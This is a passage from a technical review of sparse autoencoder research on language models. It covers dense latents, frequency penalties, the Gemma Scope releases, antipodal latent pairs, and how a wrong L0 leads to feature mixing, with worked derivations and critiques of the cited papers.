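Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for the rise in the score. Standard SAEs have the largest number of dense latents at high L0, so the penalty has the most to remove there. This could explain why the penalty's advantage grows with L0, but not why the score rises.

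### Suppressing dense latents or splitting them

An SAE can also satisfy the new penalty by splitting a dense latent into several rarer ones. Take a latent that fires on 40% of tokens, again with $\tau=10\%$. Its penalty is $\lambda(0.4+1.6)=2\lambda$. Now replace it with eight latents that have the same decoder direction, each of which fires on a different eighth of those tokens. Each has a frequency of 5%, and their combined penalty is

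$$8\,\lambda\,(0.05+0.025)=0.6\,\lambda .$$

L0 and the reconstruction are unchanged, but the penalty has fallen by 70%. The split would not have lowered the ordinary L0 penalty. An exact split is not always possible, because each new latent needs an encoder direction and a threshold that make it fire only on its share of the tokens. But the penalty still encourages this kind of split.

Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and suspect that Gated SAEs may do the same. That would explain the excess of Gated latents that fire between 1% and 10% of the time. One could check by looking for groups of latents that have nearly the same decoder direction but never fire together.

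The frequency-weighted scores are some evidence that the frequently firing latents were not merely split into less frequent ones. If one latent were split into eight that were each as uninterpretable as the original, the eight would have the same total weight as the original, so the average would not improve. But a latent that fires on a narrower set of tokens may be easier to predict even if it doesn't correspond to any feature.

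A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post on this experiment, similarly objected that several dense latents might together represent a feature with more than one dimension. Each would fire often and look uninterpretable by itself. Splitting them could improve the scores while taking the SAE further from the language model's features. The reader also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter, since the usual sparsity loss at least relates to the length of a description of the activations. A co-author replied that training methods can be ad hoc as long as the evaluation measures what one cares about. That is fair in general, but the reader doubted that automated interpretability scores measure the right thing, and the experiment provided little other evidence. Smith and colleagues had not tested the new SAEs on tasks such as steering the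 language model or detecting properties of its input.

The reconstruction results don't settle the question either. Suppressing the dense latents made reconstruction slightly worse, which suggests that they contributed something. If they had been useless, reconstruction should have been no worse at a fixed L0, because other latents could have fired in their place. However, a latent can help reconstruction without representing a feature, as always-on latents do when they reconstruct an off-centre mean. The small size of the loss also doesn't show that the dense latents carried little information, because rarer latents may now carry the same information between them.

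The DeepMind researchers do not claim that their penalty is better than the usual one. They think some dense latents may be faults and others legitimate, in which case penalizing frequency alone would be too crude. They would probably have checked more if their team had continued its work on SAEs, but in the same post they report disappointing results for SAEs on a practical task and announce that the team is giving this research lower priority. Other researchers have since run a more direct test on Gemma 2 2B, in which they removed the dense latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained.

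### Dense latents that Anthropic could interpret

In April 2025, Chen and Batson at Anthropic reported that many dense latents were interpretable after all. They inspected the ten densest latents of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of the language model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing its own input. Chen and Batson had plausible interpretations for six of the ten. Their examples include:

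- a latent for content words;
- a latent for tokens that are unlikely to end a sentence;
- a latent for possible ends of sentences or clauses;
- a latent for newlines;
- a latent for commas.

Most of these properties concern grammar or tokenization. A latent that correctly detects content words has to fire on a large share of tokens, and the passages where it fires will have no common topic, so someone looking for one could easily mistake the latent for noise. High frequency and an apparent lack of meaning are therefore weak evidence that a latent is faulty.

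Chen and Batson had expected the dense latents to split into rarer, more specific ones when 30 million latents were available. Since these ten did not, they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. This goes beyond their evidence, which is their own best interpretations of six latents. They add that the other four may only make sense as part of a larger group. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that the dense latents of separately trained SAEs span a consistent subspace even though the individual latents differ.

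It is also unclear how far the result applies to SAEs. Sun and colleagues found that most dense SAE latents come in pairs with opposite directions, but Chen and Batson found no such pairs in their transcoder. The two latents most nearly opposite in meaning, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible sentence ends, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. The latents for content words, newlines and commas had cosine similarities of about 0.5 with one another.

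### Gemma Scope 2

Despite these doubts, Google DeepMind used a frequency penalty in its next large release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The release is a collection of JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its main sparsity penalty grows with the squared distance from a target L0, like the variant that Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried. Because that penalty depends only on how many latents fire and not on which ones, McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on latents that fire often. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that all models in the collection use this second penalty. With an aggressive setting of it, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens in a sample of 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

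The evaluation does not compare these SAEs with versions trained without the frequency penalty, so it provides no further evidence about the penalty's downsides. On Gemma 3 1B, more frequent latents are still slightly less interpretable, even though none has a frequency above 10%. The link between frequency and interpretability scores is therefore not specific to dense latents. Lowering a latent's frequency might raise its score whatever its initial frequency, which is another reason to be cautious about the better scores on Gemma 2 9B.

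Other developers have fewer opportunities to use the penalty because it requires a sparsity term in the loss, which TopK and BatchTopK SAEs don't have. The original method for training JumpReLU SAEs is also hard to get working. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, L0 hardly falls during the first billion tokens or so, and training looks broken for most of the run.

Gemma Scope 2 combines the penalty with a Matryoshka loss, which encourages general latents by training smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own. In ordinary SAEs, more specific latents tend to take over parts of what a general latent should detect. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, which presents another collection of SAEs for Gemma models, recommends Matryoshka SAEs for finding general, frequent concepts such as parts of speech. But a 10% ceiling on how often a latent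 fires works against general latents for the most common concepts. One of Chen and Batson's latents appears to detect all content words, which no single latent in Gemma Scope 2 can do because content words make up far more than 10% of ordinary text.

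## Dense latents in Gemma 2 2B: a test of whether they are real features

If SAE training itself produced dense latents, they should appear whatever the activations contain. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this prediction on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They also tried to explain what individual dense latents do, and succeeded for fewer than half of them.

### Removing the dense directions and training again

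The test uses the residual stream at layer 25, the model's last layer. Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on one billion tokens of web text and identified the latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. With $P$ for the perpendicular projection onto the space that these latents span, they replaced every activation vector with

$$x'=x-Px$$

and trained a second SAE on the result. For comparison, they trained a third SAE after removing the space spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They repeated the whole experiment for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

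At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense directions had almost no dense latents, far fewer than the original SAE or the comparison. TopK holds L0 at $k$, so other latents had to take over the dense latents' firings, but hardly any of them became dense. Longer training doesn't remove dense latents. Their number stopped changing within about 100,000 steps.

This result means that dense latents must come at least partly from the activations, specifically from the directions that Sun and colleagues removed. If training produced them regardless of the data, for example because TopK always made some latents fire often, the second SAE should have had about as many as the original.

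However, the comparison matches only the number of latents. Most dense latents come in pairs with opposite directions, and each pair spans a single dimension, so the comparison probably removed more dimensions than the main experiment. It probably also removed less variance, because dense latents fire so often. Stolfo et al. (2025), in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, an earlier workshop paper, found that dense latents align with principal directions of variance. Removing enough non-dense directions to match the variance would show whether the dense latents' directions matter in particular or whether any loss of that much variance has the same effect.

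Even with a better comparison, a cause in the activations need not be a feature. Suppose 50 unrelated features are each present on 1% of tokens, independently of one another, and all have a small component along the same direction. At least one of them is present on

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39.5\%$$

of tokens. A latent with that direction could fire on about 40% of tokens and improve the reconstruction a little each time, although the language model represents no single property there. After someone removes the direction, an SAE can no longer learn this latent. The experiment would therefore give the same result for a blend of sparse features as for a truly dense feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of their dense latents are such blends and say that telling the two apart is an open problem.

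An off-centre mean could also produce dense latents that disappear in this test, since the projection removes everything in those directions, including the constant offset. But the geometry of the dense latents makes this explanation unlikely for most of them.

### Why dense latents come in opposed pairs

Most dense latents have a partner with nearly the opposite encoder and decoder directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues define the antipodality score of latent $i$ as

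$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(e_i,e_j)\,\cos(v_i,v_j).$$

If another latent's encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity of −0.95 with those of latent $i$, the score is about 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found that scores near 1 came only from opposed latents. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The same pattern appeared in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B and in JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

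The pairs arise because activations cannot be negative. A latent can add its decoder direction to the bias $b$ but cannot subtract it, so it covers only one side of $b$. If a signal takes values on both sides, the SAE needs a second latent that points the other way, unless it moves $b$ to the signal's lowest value. A single latent would then be enough, but it would fire on nearly every token.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out which solution is better for a single signal under an L1 penalty. When the penalty is small, the SAE reconstructs the signal $a$ almost perfectly, and the total activation it needs is on average

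$$\mathbb{E}\,|a-b| .$$

The median of $a$ minimises this expression. If the signal is at its lowest value on more than half of all tokens, that value is the median, and one latent is enough. Otherwise the median lies inside the range and the SAE needs a latent on each side. For a signal spread evenly between −1 and 1, a single latent with $b=-1$ has an average activation of 1, while a pair with $b=0$ has a total average activation of 0.5. Each latent of a pair fires on at most half of all tokens, which agrees with Dorrell's observation that the dense latents on Gemma 2 never fire on more than 50% of tokens.

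The SAEs that Sun and colleagues studied don't use an L1 penalty. If sparsity is measured by the number of active latents instead, the two solutions are about equally sparse, because one latent fires on each token either way. But a JumpReLU latent fires only if this reduces the error enough, so values close to $b$ need no latent. Putting $b$ where values are most common therefore reduces the number of active latents. That point is usually inside the range, so a latent is again needed on each side. TopK SAEs have much the same incentive, because a latent with a value near zero is dropped in favor of another one.

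Both explanations predict that the pairs will disappear if latents can be negative. According to Dorrell, Sun and colleagues found this with AbsoluteTopK, which keeps the activations with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu regard the requirement that activations be non-negative as a basic limitation of existing SAEs.

Signed latents would reduce the dictionary's width only slightly here. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates that if a share $p$ of the features in a dictionary of width $H$ comes in opposed pairs, signed latents reduce the required width to $H(1-p/2)$. Sun and colleagues' percentages imply about 105 dense latents among 16,384 at layer 25. If all of these and no others are paired, $p$ is 0.64% and the saving is about 50 latents. The main benefit is that a reader can interpret one signed latent instead of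 two that describe the same signal.

The pairs are also evidence against the off-centre mean as a general explanation for dense latents. A constant offset always points the same way, so a latent that reconstructs it would fire on almost every token and its opposite almost never. If both latents of a pair are dense, they must follow something that varies. The mean may still play some part, because *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector. Some signals may vary around an average far from zero, in which case the bias would supply the average and the pair would supply the deviations.

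### Six classes and how latents qualify

To find out what the dense latents represent, Sun and colleagues examined Google's Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the dense latents into six classes with automatic tests:

| Class | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text |
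| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder direction's length lies in the ten directions that affect the output scores least |
| Alphabet | At least 90% of the 100 tokens that it promotes most, or of the 100 that it suppresses most, start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, proper noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether the latent fires, with an AUC above 0.75 |
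| Principal-component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first principal component |

The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and Sun and colleagues present them as reasonable choices for illustration. They put the few latents that qualified for two classes in the class whose test they trusted more.

For the position class, they took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and measured how far each activation vector extends along a latent's decoder direction. They used this measure instead of the latent's activation because they suspected that the direction carries position information even where the latent is inactive. The correlations therefore describe directions in the language model rather than the activations of latents. A rank correlation of 0.4 is fairly weak, since it corresponds to only 16% of the variance in the ranks.

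The individual examples are more convincing than the cut-off. A latent at layer 5 responds to the beginnings of paragraphs, and extra newlines that only change the formatting don't affect it. It thus seems to track actual paragraphs, although the test that found it counts the distance from the last newline. Gao and colleagues had also found latents for position in the text among the densest in GPT-2 small. It makes sense for a language model to represent position all the time. The length of the sentence so far, for example, helps to predict a full stop.

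### Context-binding latents and the steering test

Some dense latents in the middle layers fire on long unbroken stretches of text, but the topic of these stretches changes from one text to the next. For example, a pair at layer 12 seems to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. A language model asked to explain one of these latents often gave a specific answer, such as mentions of a particular band, when it saw passages from a single text, but gave vague answers, such as lists of related items, when the passages came from different texts.

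Sun and colleagues propose that such a pair works like a register, which stores which of the topics in the current text is active. They tested this by steering. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a web text and collected the phrases on which each latent of the pair had fired. The model then wrote one continuation without steering and one steered towards each latent. To steer, they removed the pair's directions from the activations and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which latent's phrases each continuation was closer to, or marked it as unclear.

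A continuation may resemble one latent's phrases even without steering, so the score counts only cases where steering changed the judgement. It is the share of those changes that went in the intended direction. This share was 81.5% for one pair at layer 13 and 76.5% for one at layer 12. If steering merely disturbed the text, about half of the changes should go each way. Sun and colleagues considered only pairs with at least 40 changes. With 40 independent changes, a share of 75% or more would occur by chance in about one pair in a thousand. The directions therefore very probably influence what the model writes about.

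Whether the latents have a different meaning in each text is less certain. To test this, Sun and colleagues had the judge compare the continuations with phrases from other texts on which the same latents had fired. For the 11 best pairs, which were in layers 12 to 17, the judge called only 2–5% of cases unclear when the phrases came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. If each latent had one clear meaning, phrases from other texts should have worked nearly as well.

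But part of this gap would appear for almost any latent. A continuation shares names, subject and vocabulary with the text it continues, so the judge can match it more easily to phrases from that text. Running the same comparison on sparse latents with a known, fixed meaning would show how much of the gap is specific to these pairs. Sun and colleagues concede that the pairs may represent general properties too abstract for the judge to recognise.

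If these latents are registers, the usual interpretability scores underrate them, because an explanation based on some texts cannot predict a register's activations on other texts. A latent could therefore score low and still be useful to the language model.

### Nullspace latents and the entropy of predictions

After the last layer, the language model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The directions that correspond to the smallest singular values of $W_U$ have very little effect on these scores. Sun and colleagues call the space they span the quasi-nullspace of $W_U$. These directions still account for much of the residual stream's norm, so an SAE must reconstruct them to get a low error.

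At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents passed the test for this class, but 75% of those were dense, and these made up 40% of the layer's dense latents. The association with density is strong, but the test is loose. A latent can pass with only 20% of its encoder direction's length, or 4% of its squared length, in the ten directions. A random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically have about 7% of its length there.

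A signal in the quasi-nullspace can still affect predictions through the rescaling step, RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square. Write the final vector as $x=s+t$, with $t$ in the quasi-nullspace and $s$ perpendicular to it. Leaving out RMSNorm's learned weights, the scores are approximately

$$\sqrt d\;\frac{W_U^\top s}{\sqrt{\|s\|^2+\|t\|^2}} .$$

A longer $t$ increases the denominator and brings all scores closer to zero. The model's prediction becomes less certain, so its entropy rises, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. If $t$ is as long as $s$, removing it multiplies all scores by $\sqrt2$. With only two possible tokens whose scores differ by 2, removing $t$ would raise the probability of the more likely one from 88% to 94%.

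Sun and colleagues looked for this effect by removing the information along each latent's decoder direction and measuring how much the entropy of the model's predictions changed. They compared latents that had more than 30% of their encoder direction's length in the quasi-nullspace to 50 random latents. Some of the quasi-nullspace latents had a much larger effect than the random ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest. Its activation, combined with that of its opposite, also correlated strongly with the entropy.

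The random latents are a weak comparison because removing a direction with a large signal is likely to change predictions more than removing one with a small signal. The paper's best evidence that the language model uses a dense signal in an identifiable way comes from a further experiment, in which Sun and colleagues removed the pair's direction but kept RMSNorm's scaling factor at its original value. The entropy then changed much less, as one would expect if the direction acts mainly through the length of the vector.

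Removing some of the other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so the result does not hold for the whole class. Sun and colleagues speculate that these latents track other internal signals, such as attention sinks (tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content).

### Alphabet, meaningful-word and principal-component latents

Alphabet latents affect which letter the next token starts with. At layer 25, 114 latents passed the test for this. They include 21 dense latents, or 20% of the layer's dense latents, but only about 0.6% of the non-dense ones. One dense latent fires on 16% of tokens, and 99 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with T. Layer 25 is the last layer, so a latent's direct effect on the next-token scores is close to its whole effect, and its decoder direction is good evidence of what it does.

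But most alphabet latents are not dense. Some cover a longer prefix such as "br" and fire on only 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute this range of densities to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a general property among several more specific latents. An alphabet latent's density may therefore depend on how finely the SAE divides the vocabulary.

Meaningful-word latents occur mainly in the early layers. Sun and colleagues compared the firing of each latent with the parts of speech in about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with grammatical labels. Both the label and the firing are yes-or-no variables here, so the AUC reduces to

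$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12\big(1+P(\text{meaningful}\mid\text{fires})-P(\text{meaningful}\mid\text{silent})\big).$$

The score is 0.5 if the label doesn't help predict when the latent fires, and 1 if it predicts the firing perfectly. Many dense latents scored about 0.8. A latent could get this score if, for example, 85% of the tokens on which it fires are meaningful words, compared with 25% of the tokens on which it is silent.

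The label is a useful but incomplete description. Sun and colleagues also chose the broad group only after narrower ones, such as verbs, predicted the latent's firing less well, so its fit may be partly luck. But Chen and Batson independently found a dense latent for content words in a cross-layer transcoder, which makes it more credible that language models represent the distinction between content words and other words.

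The principal-component class is the least informative about meaning. One pair of opposed latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, whereas the other dense latents lie mostly outside the span of the first five. Sun and colleagues also found this pair in layer 12 SAEs with other dictionary sizes and L0 values. But they could not readily interpret the latents in this class, and a direction with large variance is not necessarily a feature.

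### How dense latents change across layers

Dense latents in the early layers mostly track grammar and position. In the middle layers they relate more to topics, and in the last layers they relate more to the output. Latents that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model, but those that track position within a sentence or paragraph are common only before layer 10. Alphabet latents become dense only at the last layer.

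The share of dense latents is nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. In layers 0 to 4, it jumps at some layers with cut-offs of 5% or 10%, but not with cut-offs of 20% or 30%, so the jumps come from latents just above the lower cut-offs. Sun and colleagues attribute the jumps to variation in SAE training rather than to differences between the layers. So at least near the 10% cut-off, the number of dense latents does not depend only on what the language model represents.

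Sun and colleagues also compared the spaces that dense latents span at different layers, using latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. They measured the median principal angle between each pair of spaces, which is near zero if the spaces largely coincide and near 90 degrees if they barely overlap. Layers 0 to 4 share one space and layers 10 to 22 share another. The last few layers differ clearly from both, probably because of the alphabet and nullspace latents.

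The comparison set, 100 random non-dense latents from each layer, gave angles near 90 degrees. This does not show that dense signals persist across layers better than sparse ones. Even if every latent had an exact counterpart at the next layer, two random samples of 100 from more than 16,000 latents would contain less than one matching pair on average.

### Whether individual dense latents match features

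The paper's title claims more than its experiments support. The experiments show that most dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations and that the language model uses some of these directions, but not that each dense latent corresponds to a feature. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and the nullspace and principal-component classes describe a latent's direction more than what it represents.

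They also warn that the dense latents may span the right space without matching the features in it. Sparsity normally helps an SAE to find the right directions, but this help disappears as features become denser. Take two independent signals along perpendicular directions, each non-zero on a share $p$ of tokens, and give each signal a pair of opposed latents. On average, $2p$ latents are active. Now rotate all four latents by 45 degrees within the same plane. The reconstruction is just as good, but whenever either signal is present, one latent in each pair generally has to fire. The average number of active latents becomes

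$$2\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)=2p\,(2-p),$$

which is $2-p$ times as many as before. If each signal is present on 1% of tokens, the wrong directions nearly double this part of L0. At 50% they increase it by half, and if both signals are always present, they cost nothing extra. An SAE then has no reason to prefer the true directions to any others in the plane.

Two findings suggest that this happens in practice. Many latents that track sentences also track paragraphs, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some combine the two signals. Training with a different random seed also changes the individual dense latents, but barely changes the space they span. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found something similar for latents that differ between seeds, and used synthetic data to show that an SAE can recover the space spanned by several true features without recovering the features themselves.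 But most of the latents in that study fire rarely, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that it applies to dense latents.

This gives some support to the reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* who worried that Google DeepMind's frequency penalty could move an SAE further from the language model's features. Sun and colleagues also see their results as a challenge to such penalties. But when a dense latent blends sparse features, splitting it could bring the SAE closer to the language model's features. The experiments don't show how many dense latents are blends.

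Dorrell treats dense pairs as a result of applying an SAE to data that do not fit its sparsity assumption. This is compatible with the findings on Gemma 2 2B, because the signal can be real even though its division into two latents comes from the SAE.

One alternative is to capture dense signals in a separate component, as *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* does. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a dense component of only 24 dimensions improved results on sparse probing and on a test of whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact. The remaining latents thus seem to isolate concepts better when they don't have to represent the dense signals as well. However, someone would still have to interpret the 24 dense dimensions, and without sparsity there is even less to indicate which directions within them are meaningful.

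## Synthetic data with known features: what a wrong L0 does

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma 2 2B, so Sun and colleagues could not check directly whether a dense latent matched one. With synthetic data, researchers choose the feature directions and how often each feature is present, then add the directions of the features present to make each activation vector. They can then compare every latent with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used such data in *Sparse but Wrong* to study L0, which most papers treat as a free choice between sparsity and reconstruction. In their experiments, an SAE recovered all the features only if its L0 was close to the true L0, the average number of features present per input. Otherwise, they found feature mixing, in which one latent's decoder direction contains parts of several features.

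### Five features and an L0 of 1.8

The smallest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature, $f_0$, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained an SAE with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average L0. They started this SAE at the correct answer, so any change had to come from the training signal. Training moved it away from that answer. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of $f_0$, but no component of one another's features. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, the same four latents gained a negative component of $f_0$.

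Mixing increased as the correlation moved away from zero in either direction, and there was none at zero. It also increased as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7, which is 15% too low. Below 1.7, the latents resembled the features too little for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso to analyse them systematically. They repeated the experiment with features that overlap slightly, as features presumably do in real networks. An L0 of 1.8 then damaged the SAE too much to study, but the same pattern appeared at 1.9.

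### Fifty features

The larger data set has 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. The most frequent feature is present on about a third of inputs and the rarest on about 5%. The correlations between features are random, some positive and some negative. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post about the same data, adds that when a feature is present, its strength averages one, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

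Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

- At 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly.
- At 5, every latent was mixed, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst.
- At 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

They conclude that setting L0 too low may be even worse than setting it too high. These three runs don't establish that, because 5 is less than half the true L0, while 18 is only 64% above it.

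The post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports a similar experiment with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, using SAE L0s closer to the true value. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed $f_0$ into all the other latents instead of giving it a latent of its own. At 3, the latents for roughly the ten most frequent features were completely broken. Too high an L0 also did serious damage, with some latents slightly wrong at 6 and most completely broken at 8.

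### Why mixing two features lowers the error

A case with two features and one active latent shows why training leaves the correct answer. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular, with length one, and let each have strength one when present. The SAE has two latents, but only one can fire on each input. It has no biases, and each latent's encoder and decoder directions are equal. If a latent with direction $v$ fires on input $x$, the reconstruction is $(v\cdot x)\,v$ and the squared error is

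$$\|x\|^2-(v\cdot x)^2 .$$

Now leave the second latent at $f_2$ and turn the first one towards $f_2$ by an angle $\theta$, so that $v_1=\cos\theta\,f_1+\sin\theta\,f_2$. When only $f_1$ is present, the error is $1-\cos^2\theta=\sin^2\theta$. When both are present, the first latent fires and the error is $2-(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2=1-\sin2\theta$. When only $f_2$ is present, the second latent reconstructs it perfectly. If $P_1$ is the share of inputs with only $f_1$ and $P_{12}$ the share with both, the expected error is

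$$P_1\sin^2\theta+P_{12}\,(1-\sin2\theta).$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the example $P_1=P_{12}=0.4$, with neither feature present on the remaining 20% of inputs. With the correct latents, $\theta$ is zero and the expected error is 0.4, because the SAE always misses $f_2$ when both features are present. For a mixed latent, they combine $f_1$ and $f_2$ with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which corresponds to $\theta=33.7°$. The error is then 0.308 on inputs with $f_1$ alone and 0.077 on inputs with both, so the expected error is

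$$0.4\times0.308+0.4\times0.077=0.154 .$$

The mixed latent makes a small error on inputs that the correct one reconstructs perfectly, but it avoids most of the large error on the others. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best angle:

$$\tan2\theta=\frac{2P_{12}}{P_1}.$$

This angle is positive if the two features ever occur together. In the example it is 31.7°, with an expected error of 0.153, so the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are nearly optimal.

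The example is unusual in that $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. The SAE could therefore reach zero error by leaving the first latent at $f_1$ and pointing the second at $f_1+f_2$. This solution also mixes the features, so it doesn't affect the conclusion that the correct latents are not optimal.

### The general theorem

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend this result to any number of perpendicular features and any $k$. Their theorem assumes a TopK SAE with as many latents as features, no biases, and equal encoder and decoder directions. If latent $i$ fires on some inputs where feature $j$ is present but feature $j$'s latent is not among the top $k$, then the correct SAE is not even a local minimum of the expected error.

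The proof adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$ to latent $i$ and rescales the latent to length one. Call the inputs just described $A$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. On these inputs, the error along the two feature directions changes from $m_j^2$ to

$$\frac{(m_j-\varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}\approx m_j^2-2\,\varepsilon\,m_i m_j .$$

On all other inputs, the error changes only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible for small $\varepsilon$. The slope of the expected error at the correct answer is therefore

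$$-2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j\mid A].$$

Strengths are positive, so this slope is negative and gradient descent adds some of feature $j$ to latent $i$. The proof also assumes that strengths vary continuously, so ties in the ranking almost never occur. The slope is steeper when the SAE drops feature $j$ more often while latent $i$ is firing, which may be why the latents for frequent features were the worst affected in the experiments. The theorem only describes what happens near the correct answer, so it does not predict how strongly the final latents will be mixed.

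The condition holds whenever some inputs contain more than $k$ features, which can happen even if $k$ equals the true L0. For example, if five independent features are each present on 40% of inputs, 32% of inputs contain three or more. A TopK SAE with $k=2$ has to drop at least one feature on each of these inputs, whereas a BatchTopK SAE with the same average L0 can use more latents on them and fewer elsewhere. The paper's experiments use BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to TopK as well, but their theorem implies that an L0 that is correct for BatchTopK may be too low for TopK.

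If features never occur together, the SAE never has to drop one, and the theorem doesn't apply. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the correct dictionary is optimal for a wide enough SAE in the limit where almost no input contains more than one feature. The proof assumes some conditions on the features' directions.

### Why uncorrelated features did not mix

The theorem only partly fits the five-feature experiment. It predicts positive mixing for all features that occur together, whatever their correlation. The four features other than $f_0$ are uncorrelated with each other, and any two of them occur together on 16% of inputs, yet their latents did not mix. When $f_0$ has a correlation of −0.4 with each of the others, it still occurs together with each on at least 6% of inputs, but the mixing was negative.

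In a remark after the proof, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the correlation determines the sign of $\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j\mid A]$, and that anti-correlated features therefore mix negatively. This contradicts the proof, which relies on $m_i m_j$ being positive on every input in $A$.

The most likely explanation is the decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out but the trained SAEs have. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied an even simpler SAE with one latent and two features. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them without mixing in the other. The bias learned the other feature with a strength of 0.2, equal to the share of inputs on which that feature was present. When the features were anti-correlated, the latent also learned a negative component of the other feature.

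A short calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose the latent fires whenever feature $i$ is present, with strength one, and feature $j$ has no latent. Along the direction of feature $j$, the SAE outputs the bias $b$ when the latent is silent and $b+\varepsilon$ when it fires. The squared error is smallest when each output equals the average strength of feature $j$ on those inputs. If feature $j$ also has strength one, this gives

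$$b=P(j\mid\text{not }i),\qquad \varepsilon=P(j\mid i)-P(j\mid\text{not }i).$$

The mixing $\varepsilon$ has the same sign as the correlation and is zero when the features are independent. Without a bias, $b$ is zero and $\varepsilon=P(j\mid i)$, which is positive if the two features ever occur together, as the theorem predicts.

When L0 is too low, feature $j$ has a latent but some of its firings are dropped, and the same reasoning applies to the missing part. BatchTopK compares activations across a large batch, so whether a feature's firing is dropped depends almost entirely on the feature's own strength. If features $i$ and $j$ are independent, the missing part of $j$ is then unrelated to $i$, and the bias can absorb its average. Under TopK, a feature's firing is more likely to be dropped when other features are present, so TopK SAEs might mix even independent features despite having a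 bias.

An easy test of this explanation would be to repeat the experiment at zero correlation with the bias fixed at zero. If the explanation is right, positive mixing should appear.

The formula also suggests that negative mixing is a smaller problem in language models than in this data, because $\varepsilon$ cannot be more negative than $-P(j\mid\text{not }i)$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso worry that a latent for French poetry would contain a negative component of Harry Potter, since the two topics rarely occur together. That component would be tiny, because only a tiny share of text is about Harry Potter. The limit is looser in the synthetic data, where about 40 of the 50 features are present on more than 10% of inputs, which would make them dense by the usual standard. Positive mixing can be strong even when feature $j$ is rare, because $P(j\mid i)$ is close to one if $j$ nearly always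 accompanies $i$.

### What this means for sparsity–reconstruction plots

According to *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, ranking SAEs by sparsity–reconstruction plots assumes that lower reconstruction error at a given L0 means a better SAE, and that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other.

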